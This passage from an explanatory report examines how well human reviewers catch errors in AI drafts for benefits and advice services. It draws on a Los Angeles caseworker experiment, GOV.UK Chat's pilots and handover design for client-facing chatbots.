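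### PeerCoPilot, reviewed beside the client

Peer-support workers use their own experience of mental illness or addiction to help others with their health, housing and income. With PeerCoPilot, they type in a client's situation during a session and receive suggested goals, local services and follow-up questions. The worker reads the suggestions with the client present and decides which to use. No supervisor checks the suggestions first, but the client can immediately say that a service is too far away or that she has already tried it.

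PeerCoPilot picks services from a database of over 1,300 that staff at a New Jersey organisation have vetted. In tests, it gave correct contact details for every service it recommended, compared with 56% for GPT-4o mini, a general model without the database. But a vetted database helps only where it has enough entries. Two expert peer workers rated the usefulness of the recommended services on a five-point scale. PeerCoPilot scored 4.5 against the general model's 4.1 in a health scenario, but 3.7 against 4.4 in a housing scenario, where the database had fewer entries. A worker who checked only that each housing service was real would have missed the better ones that were not in the database.

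Nine peer workers and six clients also tried both tools without knowing which was which. All nine workers were willing to use PeerCoPilot, and six preferred its goals and questions. The clients tended to prefer the general model because it was simpler, but some needed a translator, and *PeerCoPilot* warns against reading much into their preference. In a separate test, three workers took an average of 9 minutes 25 seconds to write a plan with the tool and 10 minutes 20 seconds without it. With only three people, the 55-second difference could easily be chance. One expert thought the plans written with the tool were more specific. None of these tests measured how often workers noticed a wrong suggestion, so they don't show that staff review protects clients.

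### A review form

A review form can combine the useful parts of these arrangements. Suppose Denise's county had used its chatbot as a staff-assist tool. Her question arrives at 9 p.m. on 20 March, and a caseworker opens the draft the next morning, ten days before the deadline. The last column shows how the caseworker would complete the form.

| Stage | What the form contains | Denise's question |
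|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The client's own words | "How long do I have to appeal?" |
| | Facts from the case file that could change the answer | Receives SNAP; benefits stop on 1 April |
| | The draft, with the source passage and its date beside each claim | "You can request a hearing within 90 days"; county page on hearings |
| | Known error modes for this type of question | Draft may leave out the earlier deadline for keeping benefits |
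| What the reviewer checks against the source | Dates, amounts and contact details | 90 days is correct |
| | Whether the source is current and covers this place and benefit | Yes |
| | Exceptions that apply to this client | Yes: she must ask by 31 March to keep her benefits |
| | Anything missing that the client would lose by not knowing | The 31 March deadline; how to request a hearing |
| What the reviewer checks in the wording | Clear language, no needless orders, no promises | Clear |
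| Decision | Approve; correct and approve; reject and write a new answer; ask the client for more facts; pass to a specialist | Correct and approve |
| What the system records | Draft, final answer, reviewer, time taken and sources opened | Added the 31 March deadline and a link to the request form; 4 minutes |
| | Reason for any change: wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or style only | Incomplete |
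| | Likely harm if the draft had gone out | Serious: months without benefits |
| | Error register entry | Missed exception on appeals |

The caseworker would have approved Denise's draft if she had compared it only with the linked page, which mentions just the 90 days. She looks for the second deadline because of the case file and the known error mode. To catch a type of error that nobody has recorded yet, she has to ask what is missing, so reviewers need to know the subject well enough to answer that question.

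Software can fill in everything the reviewer sees and most of what the system records. But the reviewer should have to tick the checks herself, and the form should not preselect "approve". For a question about opening hours, the form can show only the first check and the decision.

Recording the reason for each change separates corrections from changes of style, which were common on the Indian crisis hotline. When a reviewer changes a draft because it was wrong, incomplete or unsafe, the form should go to whoever keeps the error register. That person can then look for the same fault in answers other reviewers have already approved, and contact the affected clients while they still have time to act.

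## How often reviewers catch wrong answers

A caseworker can complete a review form and still approve a wrong answer. The published results for Caddy, the debt-advice letters and PeerCoPilot don't show how often this happens. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles, which Gosciak and colleagues published in March 2026.

### The experiment

The caseworkers, who help people apply for benefits, had about four years' experience on average. They dealt with many programmes, so few were specialists in SNAP. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP, drawn from the 770-question test described earlier. A card beside each question gave facts about the client, such as age, disability and type of work. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use outside help, including Google and chatbots.

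A random 31 of the 125 caseworkers answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had generated the suggestions beforehand with two OpenAI models. SNAP experts helped them pick the most helpful right suggestion for each question and, for 35 questions, the most plausible wrong one. Mixing right and wrong suggestions let the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy for each caseworker anywhere from 53% (24 of 45 right) to 100%.

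| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The questions were difficult because they reflected mistakes that trained government staff had made. Guessing would have scored 20–25%. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, but the median time per question was about the same with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

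The 40% average improvement mentioned earlier is Nava's summary of this experiment, which Nava's chatbot inspired. The improvement is relative, equal to about 20 percentage points over the 49% that caseworkers scored alone. The experiment used suggestions prepared in advance, so the figure doesn't measure how caseworkers performed with the real tool at work.

### What a wrong suggestion did

To see the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers looked only at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion. They sorted these questions by how well caseworkers without a chatbot had answered them.

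| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Correct chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers most on hard questions, where they tripled accuracy. Incorrect suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which caseworkers answered correctly three-quarters of the time on their own but less than a third of the time when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer.

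Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 18.5% of the time. Some others rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong option, so the catch rate was somewhat higher, but their clients would still have been misinformed. At 18.5%, reviewers would correct about two of the ten misleading answers on appeals, instead of the seven expected under the 70% catch rate used in earlier examples.

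Caseworkers did even worse on questions where the client's circumstances change the answer, such as the earlier one about medical travel costs. They got 33% of these right on their own and 7% after a wrong suggestion. The experiment included only four such questions, so the figures are rough. But Denise lost her benefits because of a missed exception, and this result suggests that reviewers would often fail to catch that kind of error.

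### Why better chatbots stopped helping

Raising the chatbot's accuracy from 80–93% to 96–100% improved caseworkers' scores by only three points. Anyone who copied every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, but the caseworkers who saw those suggestions averaged 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", which was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. Even with a chatbot that was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

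The likely reason is that caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. After the test, they estimated how often the suggestions had been right, and their estimates had almost no relationship to the truth (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). They reported using about 70% of the suggestions. How often they agreed with the chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality, or between the start and end of the test.

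Suppose a caseworker rejects 30 of every 100 chatbot suggestions without knowing which are wrong. If the chatbot is 60% accurate, about 12 of the rejected suggestions are wrong and 18 are right. If it is 98% accurate, about 29 of the 30 are right. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore both happen because the caseworker can't tell which suggestions are wrong. A provider that only tells staff to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, will reduce one problem but increase the other.

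More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better, so a provider should test its reviewers before assuming that its longest-serving staff will catch the most errors.

### How accurate a chatbot must be to help

The question-level figures make it possible to calculate the accuracy at which a chatbot starts to help. Let *p* be the chatbot's accuracy. Let *N* be caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, *R* their accuracy after a right suggestion and *W* their accuracy after a wrong one. With the chatbot, their average accuracy is

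*pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*

The chatbot breaks even when this equals *N*, which happens at

*p* = (*N* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

The break-even point for all 35 questions is (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. It is 81% for easy questions, 56% for medium ones and 17% for hard ones. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help with questions that caseworkers usually get wrong, but even a fairly good one can do harm on questions they usually get right.

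These percentages are calculated from the study's data; Gosciak and colleagues did not report them. The formula assumes that caseworkers rely on an inaccurate chatbot as much as on an accurate one. Their behaviour in the experiment roughly fits that assumption, but caseworkers who use an inaccurate chatbot for months may learn to ignore it.

The figure for easy questions is especially uncertain because it rests on four questions. It is also uncertain because the researchers classed questions as easy if the caseworkers without a chatbot had done well on them, and some of that success may have been luck. If those caseworkers' true accuracy were 70% instead of 75%, the break-even point would fall from 81% to 72%.

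Nava's real chatbot is close to this range, scoring 85% on the multiple-choice questions and 76% on the open versions. If it scored 85% on easy questions, its suggestions would raise caseworkers' accuracy on them from 75% to 77%, but if it scored 76%, they would lower it to 72%. On hard questions, even a score of 76% would raise caseworkers' accuracy from 22% to about 55%. The chatbot may do better on easy questions than its overall scores suggest, so a provider needs to test each type of question separately.

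A chatbot that breaks even on average can still leave some clients worse off. Suppose 100 clients ask easy questions and the chatbot is 85% accurate. About nine clients get a right answer they would not otherwise have had, but about seven get a wrong answer to a question the caseworker alone would have answered correctly. If the nine asked about office procedures and the seven about appeal deadlines, the chatbot would have done more harm than good.

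### How far the results apply to real work

Some features of the experiment probably made errors harder to catch than they are at work. Caseworkers could not look anything up, and the suggestions quoted no sources, although Nava's real chatbot quotes them. The experts had also chosen the most plausible wrong suggestions. A Caddy supervisor who knows the subject and opens the links should catch more than 18.5% of wrong drafts.

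Other features made the task easier. The test was multiple-choice, so the right answer was always on the screen, whereas Denise's draft gave no hint that a second deadline existed. The caseworkers also did not have to write a question for the chatbot, which matters because advisers at Citizens Advice found that vague questions produced poorer answers.

About 37% of participants failed an attention check halfway through. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers also get distracted. The results were similar among those who passed, so inattention alone doesn't explain the missed errors.

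In a live service, some staff will ignore the tool. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65% of those with access used it. They asked an average of 14 questions each, roughly one a week, and use declined over time. If caseworkers seldom use a tool, it will mislead few clients, but the caseworkers will also go without its help on hard questions, where it could do the most good.

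A provider also cannot rely on staff's opinion of a tool. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials rated it highly, and its questions were substantially better than those in old case files. But in a randomised trial, officials with the tool worked no better and no faster than officials without it. The comparison with old files was misleading because even officials without the tool did better in the trial than the files would suggest.

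### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, questions whether government policy on algorithms should rely so heavily on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and argues that they depend on reviewers to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most people do poorly. People also often override algorithms that are right, and a rule telling them to use their judgement doesn't fix either problem.

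Green's second objection is that requiring staff to approve a tool's output can lead an agency to adopt a faulty tool that it would never let decide alone. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the output. Green wants agencies to show beforehand that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. Green also wants the public to be able to review that justification and refuse the tool.

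Even a weak check is better than none once a provider has decided to use the tool, but Green is concerned with the decision itself. Suppose a county rejects a client-facing chatbot because 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, then adopts it as a staff-assist tool because caseworkers will check the drafts. If the caseworkers correct 18.5% of the errors, about 16 wrong answers in every 100 still reach clients.

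The Los Angeles experiment supports Green's view of reviewers, since caseworkers missed most wrong suggestions. But it also complicates his argument, because caseworkers with a chatbot still gave far more right answers than those without. Caseworkers can also look up facts such as an appeal deadline, while many of the algorithms in this debate predict events that nobody can look up, such as whether a child will come to harm. A provider can therefore have good reason to use a staff-assist tool even if its reviewers are fallible, as long as it has measured how the tool and the reviewers perform together and doesn't rely only on the assurance that staff check every answer.

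### Whether officials simply defer to computers

Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants judged teachers' performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from an expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants produced the same result.

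The participants may still have been bad at catching errors, because people can trust an algorithm and an expert equally and be wrong to trust either. In one of the experiments, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this bias, possibly because a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had recently made them more alert to it.

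Dutch police officers also used algorithmic advice selectively. In the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, they trusted and followed recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system when the recommendations matched their professional intuition. Child-welfare caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, were likewise unlikely to change a decision to match an algorithm's risk score.

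These findings fit those from Los Angeles if reliance depends on how sure people already are. Police officers and child-welfare caseworkers had their own view of a case and tended to keep it. Many of the benefits caseworkers had no firm view about an obscure SNAP rule, so they were easier to sway. A reviewer is therefore most likely to catch a draft that contradicts something she knows, and least likely to catch a mistake she would have made herself. A caseworker who thinks 90 days is the only deadline would take Denise's draft as confirmation.

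Reviewers are most useful when they have information the tool lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they had information the model lacked. The adviser who took a client's call has this kind of information, as does a supervisor who knows how the local office handles late appeals.

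### Quoted sources

The most promising change to the draft itself is to put the source passage beside each claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on a similar idea, using a chatbot that analyses data. Some participants saw citations that linked each statement to the analysis behind it, some saw the computer code, and others saw no explanation. Citations led people to rate wrong statements as less accurate, and either citations or code tended to raise their ratings of correct ones. This suggests that citations helped people tell correct statements from wrong ones, rather than making them more or less trusting overall.

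The citations also made people rate the chatbot as less reliable overall, perhaps because its errors were easier to see. In a benefits office, that could lead staff to reject more correct answers. The participants were rating statements, not deciding what to tell a client. Gosciak and colleagues are still studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

A general explanation of the tool's reasoning seems less useful than a quoted passage, which the reviewer can compare with the claim. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, and Green concludes that they do not improve oversight. A quoted passage cannot show an exception on another page, so the provider should also show the related rule, for example by attaching both deadlines to every draft about appeals.

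Reviewers also have to use the sources properly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot and could check its answers. Although 87% used at least one fact-checking tool, both over-reliance and under-reliance on the chatbot persisted. People who trusted the chatbot tended to check its answers by asking it more questions, and opening more outside web pages did not predict greater accuracy. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm and friendly. A draft for a distressed client should be warm, so the review form should list its factual claims separately in plain language.

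### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score gives the reviewer an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. It is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers scored at 90% are right. A provider can check this with its own test questions.

Even a calibrated confidence score may not help much. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which scores improved people's sense of when to trust a tool but not their accuracy, because the people and the tool made similar mistakes. Some methods also base the score on how often a model gives the same answer, so a model that gets a question wrong ten times out of ten, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the tests by Simpson and colleagues, would receive a high score. Scores are probably best used to decide which drafts to send to a specialist, and a high score should never exempt a draft about appeals from review.

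Gosciak and colleagues found little support in earlier research for general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes," and note that a warning can also make people distrust right answers. For example, if a warning banner led caseworkers to reject 100 more suggestions from a chatbot that is 85% accurate, and they still could not tell which suggestions were wrong, about 85 of those rejections would be mistakes.

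A specific warning should cause less of this damage. For example, "Check for the earlier deadline if benefits are about to stop" would appear only on drafts about appeals, and the reviewer would know what to look for. No experiment described here has tested such a warning on caseworkers, but it is easy to try, and the provider can compare drafts that carry it with similar drafts that do not.

### Answering before seeing the draft

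People who see the chatbot's answer first may judge everything else against it. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* did this, including some who did not trust the chatbot. Green's review of the evidence suggests that reviewers do better if they form their own answer first.

If a caseworker writes a full answer before she opens the draft, the tool saves her almost no time. She could instead note the points she expects to find. For Denise's question, she might write "90 days; earlier date to keep benefits; how to ask", which takes a few seconds and makes the missing deadline obvious. This works only for rules she knows. Caseworkers on their own got 22% of the hard questions right, so many of their notes on such questions would be wrong or blank. A blank note is still useful, because the office then knows to send the draft to someone familiar with the subject.

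Another approach is to show reviewers the case against the draft. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people recruited online difficult questions and let them discuss each one with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. That half did better on the questions the model got wrong, but no better overall. A provider might therefore have the tool list reasons why its draft could be wrong for the client only where an error would do serious harm. The participants were not trained caseworkers, and newer models may write more persuasive arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones.

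### More time

Human reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" because they have many cases to review, Green says in an article by Hindi (2025), in *Green*. The caseworkers in Los Angeles spent less than 40 seconds on a typical question, close to the 45 seconds per answer in the earlier staffing example.

Reviewers need more than 40 seconds to open a source and compare it with the client's file, but extra time alone may only make them more confident. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Half also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage.

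None of these experiments varied only the time reviewers had, so they can't show how many minutes a reviewer needs for each draft. A provider can base review time on particular tasks, such as opening the official page and reading the client's letter, by timing a few experienced staff as they do them. It can then use the result to plan its staffing.

### Training on known errors

Green reviews evidence that training can reduce people's tendency to accept a computer's output but does not eliminate it. What staff learn in training also matters. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which an AI tool improved people's accuracy only if they had a correct idea of how well it performed. The caseworkers in their own experiment did not develop that understanding by using the chatbot for 45 questions, so practice alone is unlikely to be enough.

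A trainer could use the error register to prepare 20 drafts for staff to review, ten right and ten wrong, and tell them the correct answer after each one. The right drafts matter because staff who see only errors may learn to reject everything. Most of the wrong drafts should contain errors from the register, but two or three should contain errors that aren't on it, so that staff don't learn to look only for faults they already know. The trainer should record separately how many wrong drafts each person catches and how many right ones they reject.

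No trial has shown that this kind of training helps benefits staff catch more errors. In Nava's pilot, the heaviest users were at organisations where staff took part in training, managers kept encouraging them to use the tool and colleagues helped one another. This is evidence that training and support can reduce under-reliance, though the organisations keenest on the tool may also have been the ones that trained their staff.

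### Withholding the draft

For some questions, the best remedy may be not to show caseworkers a draft. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the questions that matter most to clients, such as those about eligibility. But some of these are the questions caseworkers are worst at answering alone. Withholding a fairly accurate draft would then leave more clients with wrong answers, unless the office sent the question to a specialist.

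The case for withholding drafts is stronger on topics that staff already know well, because a wrong suggestion does the most damage there and a right one adds little. A provider can find these topics by having one group of staff answer its test questions with the tool and another group answer them without it. If the group without the tool does better on a topic such as reporting a change of address, the provider can switch off drafts for that topic and repeat the comparison when the tool improves.

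## Supervising tools that answer clients directly

When a client-facing tool answers, nobody can add a missing deadline before the client reads it. The provider has to rely on other controls, and each stops some errors but misses others:

| Control | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on subject | Answers on topics where the tool did badly in tests | Errors on permitted topics |
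| Approved sources | Invented services; another country's rules | Outdated pages; exceptions on pages the search did not retrieve |
| Refusal | Guesses where the sources have no answer | Confident wrong answers |
| Clarifying questions | General answers to clients whom an exception covers | Exceptions the tool does not ask about |
| Handover | Harm to clients in distress, in danger or close to a deadline | Clients whose messages contain no trigger |
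| Live alerts | Sudden faults, such as a filter that starts blocking one language | Errors that have been there since launch |
| Review after the fact | Repeats of an error staff have found | Rare errors; harm already done |

Several of these controls would not have stopped the chatbot's answer to Denise, because she asked a permitted question, the search found an approved page, and the chatbot had no reason to refuse. A clarifying question would have been more likely to help. If the chatbot had asked whether her benefits were about to stop, her reply could have led the search to the earlier deadline.

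### Refusals and clarifying questions

Developers have to build the tool to decline questions it can't answer, and test that it does, because general chatbots rarely say when they lack an answer. When researchers at the Open Data Institute made such chatbots answer more briefly, the answers became less factually accurate, so a provider that shortens its tool's answers should repeat its tests.

Refusing more questions can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right, an accuracy of 85%. Its developers then make it refuse the 200 hardest questions, half of which it had been getting right. It now answers 800 questions and gets 750 right, or about 94%, but 100 clients have lost a correct answer. A provider should therefore report the share of questions answered beside the accuracy figure. When the tool refuses a question, it should also tell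 the client where to get help.

Clarifying questions can help some of these clients, but the provider shouldn't leave the choice of questions entirely to the model. Staff can take them from the error register. On appeals, for instance, the chatbot could always ask whether the client has a letter saying that benefits will stop, and what date it gives. Clients may give up if they're asked too many questions, so the chatbot should ask only those that could change its advice. If a client can't answer one, the chatbot can explain what applies in each case.

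### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

GOV.UK Chat combines most of these controls. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and a transparency record from DSIT, the department responsible for the tool, describe the version that the government piloted in late 2025. It worked roughly like this:

1. Software looked for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it found one, it rejected the question and told the user.
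2. A filter blocked inappropriate questions, and a language model sorted the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that published guidance could answer.
3. The search looked for relevant passages in about 100,000 pages of guidance.
4. The model wrote an answer with links to its sources. If the guidance covered only part of the question, the user got a partial answer.
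5. A language model checked the finished answer for personal advice, poor quality and unsuitable language. The user saw the answer only if it passed.

No staff member took part in these steps. In the transparency record's entry on human review, DSIT describes users checking the linked pages themselves. The terms and conditions in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) make users responsible for checking accuracy. Staff test and monitor the system, but no one except the user checks an individual answer before the user acts on it. This is a weak safeguard against omissions, because an exception missing from the answer may also be missing from the linked page.

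### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots found

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots, with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions in all:

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question, so the 10% counted as inaccurate were not necessarily all false. Denise's answer, though, was also true but incomplete.

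The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. In the web pilot, some users got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so the team added clarifying questions. If the 90% accuracy figure refers only to the questions it answered, then of every 100 questions in scope, the chatbot answered about 79 fully accurately, gave faulty or incomplete answers to nine, and left 12 unanswered.

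The filters also stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful or inappropriate replies. That result is encouraging for deliberate misuse, but clients like Denise ask in good faith. In a survey of app users with 45 responses, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied.

New app users see three short messages, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The messages explain what the chatbot is for, warn that AI can make mistakes and encourage users to check the sources, and describe how the government uses their data.

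Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, but the chatbot could not transfer them to one. The team hopes to eventually connect users with departmental staff in the same chat.

### GOV.UK Chat since its launch

GOV.UK Chat became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Tax, driving and transport, and benefits were the most popular subjects. The agency reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot but gave no new accuracy figure. At the pilot's rates, 15,000 questions would produce up to about 1,300 faulty or incomplete answers.

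The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the chatbot on common tax questions that May. It handled some well, such as whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest needs to file a tax return. But it also answered that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. The tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. The group's results, published in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), suggested accuracy below 90%, though the sample was small and covered only tax.

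Another question was whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No". The rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a person with another £3,000 of income could have to repay. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would have missed that. Asking about other income would have fixed this answer. Otherwise, the chatbot could have put the condition before the "no".

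The Government Digital Service plans to make the chatbot more conversational in March 2027 so that it guides users towards more complete answers, according to *GOV.UK app*, a page of its digital roadmap. Users will also begin to see an answer before the model has finished writing it. This should make the wait feel shorter (answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in testing), but a filter that checks the whole answer cannot withhold a sentence the user has already read. The agency has acknowledged that it would need to redesign some of its safety filters.

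The roadmap page lists no handover to advisers. Government helplines remain open, and Singapore's government likewise says the chatbot it began testing in August is not a replacement for helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). But a client who has to leave a chatbot to phone a helpline must find the number, wait in a queue and explain everything again.

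### Designing a handover

A handover needs a trigger, a person to receive it, a time limit, a record of the conversation and a plan for when the office is closed. Denise's county might begin with these rules, then adjust the times to the staff it has:

| Trigger | Example | Who takes over | How soon | What the client sees if nobody is on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | "I can't do this any more" | Adviser with crisis training | Two minutes | A crisis line that is open now |
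| Danger | "Can I apply without him finding out?" | Safeguarding lead | Two minutes | Emergency number and specialist helpline; a call back only at a time the client says is safe |
| Deadline | "My benefits stop on 1 April" | Benefits caseworker | Same or next working day, and before the deadline | Approved text on the deadline, a form that works at any hour and a time for a call |
| Repeated question | "That isn't what I asked" | Helpline adviser | Ten minutes | A choice of times for a call |
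| Request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | Helpline adviser | Ten minutes | Opening hours and a choice of times for a call |

**Triggers.** Some crisis helplines use software that scans messages for keywords and refers the most urgent cases to a counsellor, as Neville describes. Keywords alone can miss urgent messages. "Can I apply without him finding out?" contains no word for violence, and a list of English keywords won't catch messages in Spanish. A language model can recognise more indirect signs, but it will also raise more false alarms.

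Suppose the county has 10,000 conversations a month, of which 50 involve danger. A trigger that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would produce 45 genuine handovers and about 300 false alarms, so fewer than one in seven handovers would be genuine. A stricter trigger that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% would cut false alarms to about 100, but it would miss five more people in danger each month. The extra false alarms are probably worth the staff time when the trigger is for danger, provided they don't delay the genuine cases. The county can use a stricter trigger for repeated questions.

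**The person who takes over** from the chatbot should be able to act on the problem. A receptionist who can only pass on a message makes the client wait a second time. The case should stay open until a staff member records that they have reached the client. If the time limit passes first, the case should go to a supervisor. The chatbot should not promise the client an adviser until one has accepted the case.

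The adviser needs a record of the client's own words, the tool's answers, what triggered the handoff, any deadline, the client's language and a safe way to make contact. An AI summary can save reading time but may omit a detail, so the full conversation should appear below it. The client should know that staff will read the conversation. If the chatbot rejects messages that contain phone numbers, as GOV.UK Chat does, the county also needs a separate form for contact details.

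At nine in the evening, when the office was closed, the tool could have shown Denise a message like this: "Our office opens at 8 a.m. If a letter says your benefits will stop, ask for a hearing before the date in the letter to keep them. You can use this form now. What time tomorrow should we call?" The form matters most to a client who writes on the last evening before the deadline, when a call the next morning would be too late.

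The county should rehearse all this before launch. Staff can write test conversations in every language the chatbot supports, some with the trigger in the middle of an ordinary question and others with no trigger. They then count missed triggers and false alarms, and time how long a person takes to join the conversation, including at lunchtime and after closing.

### Handing over answers the tool is unsure about

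A provider can also set a confidence threshold and have staff review every output that scores below it. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found that the same threshold can lead to very different amounts of review. She tested this on the classification of parliamentary questions by topic, not on client conversations. The review was also hypothetical, so the results don't show how many errors staff would catch.

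Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She ran it in eight setups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples and whether the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels in different setups.

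Yorke then flagged every output that scored below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the setup. In the standard setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs and helped somewhat, with 83.6% accuracy among the rest compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, barely above the overall 68.5%. The model's scores in this setup were close to the maximum even for labels that differed from the human ones.

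The way Yorke extracted the scores may explain part of this. When the model reasoned first, the score could come from a point in the text before its final answer. A provider's software could have the same flaw without anyone noticing.

If a service answers 400 questions a day and each review takes three minutes, a threshold that flags 0.9% of answers creates about 11 minutes of work a day, while one that flags 41% creates more than eight hours. A change to the model or its instructions could therefore overwhelm the reviewers or leave them with almost nothing to check. The provider could instead send staff a fixed share of answers, such as the lowest-scoring 10%. That would keep the workload steady, but it wouldn't find more errors if wrong answers score as highly as right ones.

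A provider also cannot assume that an answer is right because several versions of a tool agree on it. For 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label, which differed from the human label. When Yorke kept only the questions on which every setup agreed, the standard setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A chatbot that refuses its hardest questions raises its measured accuracy in the same way.

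When the provider retests the tool after a change, it should record both the share of answers flagged and the share of unflagged answers that contain errors. UK guidance in Yorke's review of official documents also recommends testing handover triggers.

### Sarah, an agent for trafficking survivors

Sarah, the IRC's AI career coach for trafficking survivors, helps clients identify their strengths, prepare a CV, practise for interviews and look for jobs. It carries information from one step to the next, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. For example, if it is wrong about what work a client is allowed to do, it may suggest unsuitable jobs for weeks. A tool like this should repeat the important facts at the start of each stage and ask the client to confirm them.

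Sarah can also examine an employment contract for signs of exploitation. This is much riskier than giving advice on a CV, because a survivor who trusts a mistaken all-clear could end up back in the kind of work she escaped. A trained adviser should read the contract before the survivor signs it, even if the tool finds nothing wrong.

The International Rescue Committee has published only general statements about how it supervises the AI tool Sarah. It describes Sarah as a complement to human services, with clear limitations, and says that it continuously monitors, tests and refines the system. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which helped build Sarah, advised on privacy and oversight. The launch announcement gives no handover procedure, response times or error rates, so other providers cannot yet judge how well the supervision works or copy it.

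They will also have to write many of their own tests. Our Wave's *Are AI tools safe for survivors* notes that no validated benchmark measures AI safety for survivors of sexual violence, a group that includes many trafficking survivors.

Handing clients over to a human adviser is difficult because some use a chatbot to avoid talking to a person. Many survivors find hotlines and live staff intimidating or unsafe, according to the International Rescue Committee's *IRC and HPE launch AI-powered platform* (2025). An automatic transfer could drive them away, so the tool should explain who the adviser is and let the client decline. If the provider would alert staff to some threats without a client's agreement, it should tell clients this before they start using the tool.

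### Alerts and checks after the answer

Software can monitor a live service for changes that would be hard to notice in any one conversation. GOV.UK Chat's automated monitoring, for example, flags possible safety and quality problems for staff to examine. Denise's county could set an alert for a jump in refusals in one language, or for an answer whose source page has changed since the answer was last tested. Someone on duty needs the authority to switch off a topic and show fixed text in its place.

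No such alert would have picked up Denise's conversation, because the chatbot had been giving the same incomplete answer since launch and clients had no reason to complain until they lost their benefits. Someone who knows the rules has to read the answers to find this kind of error.

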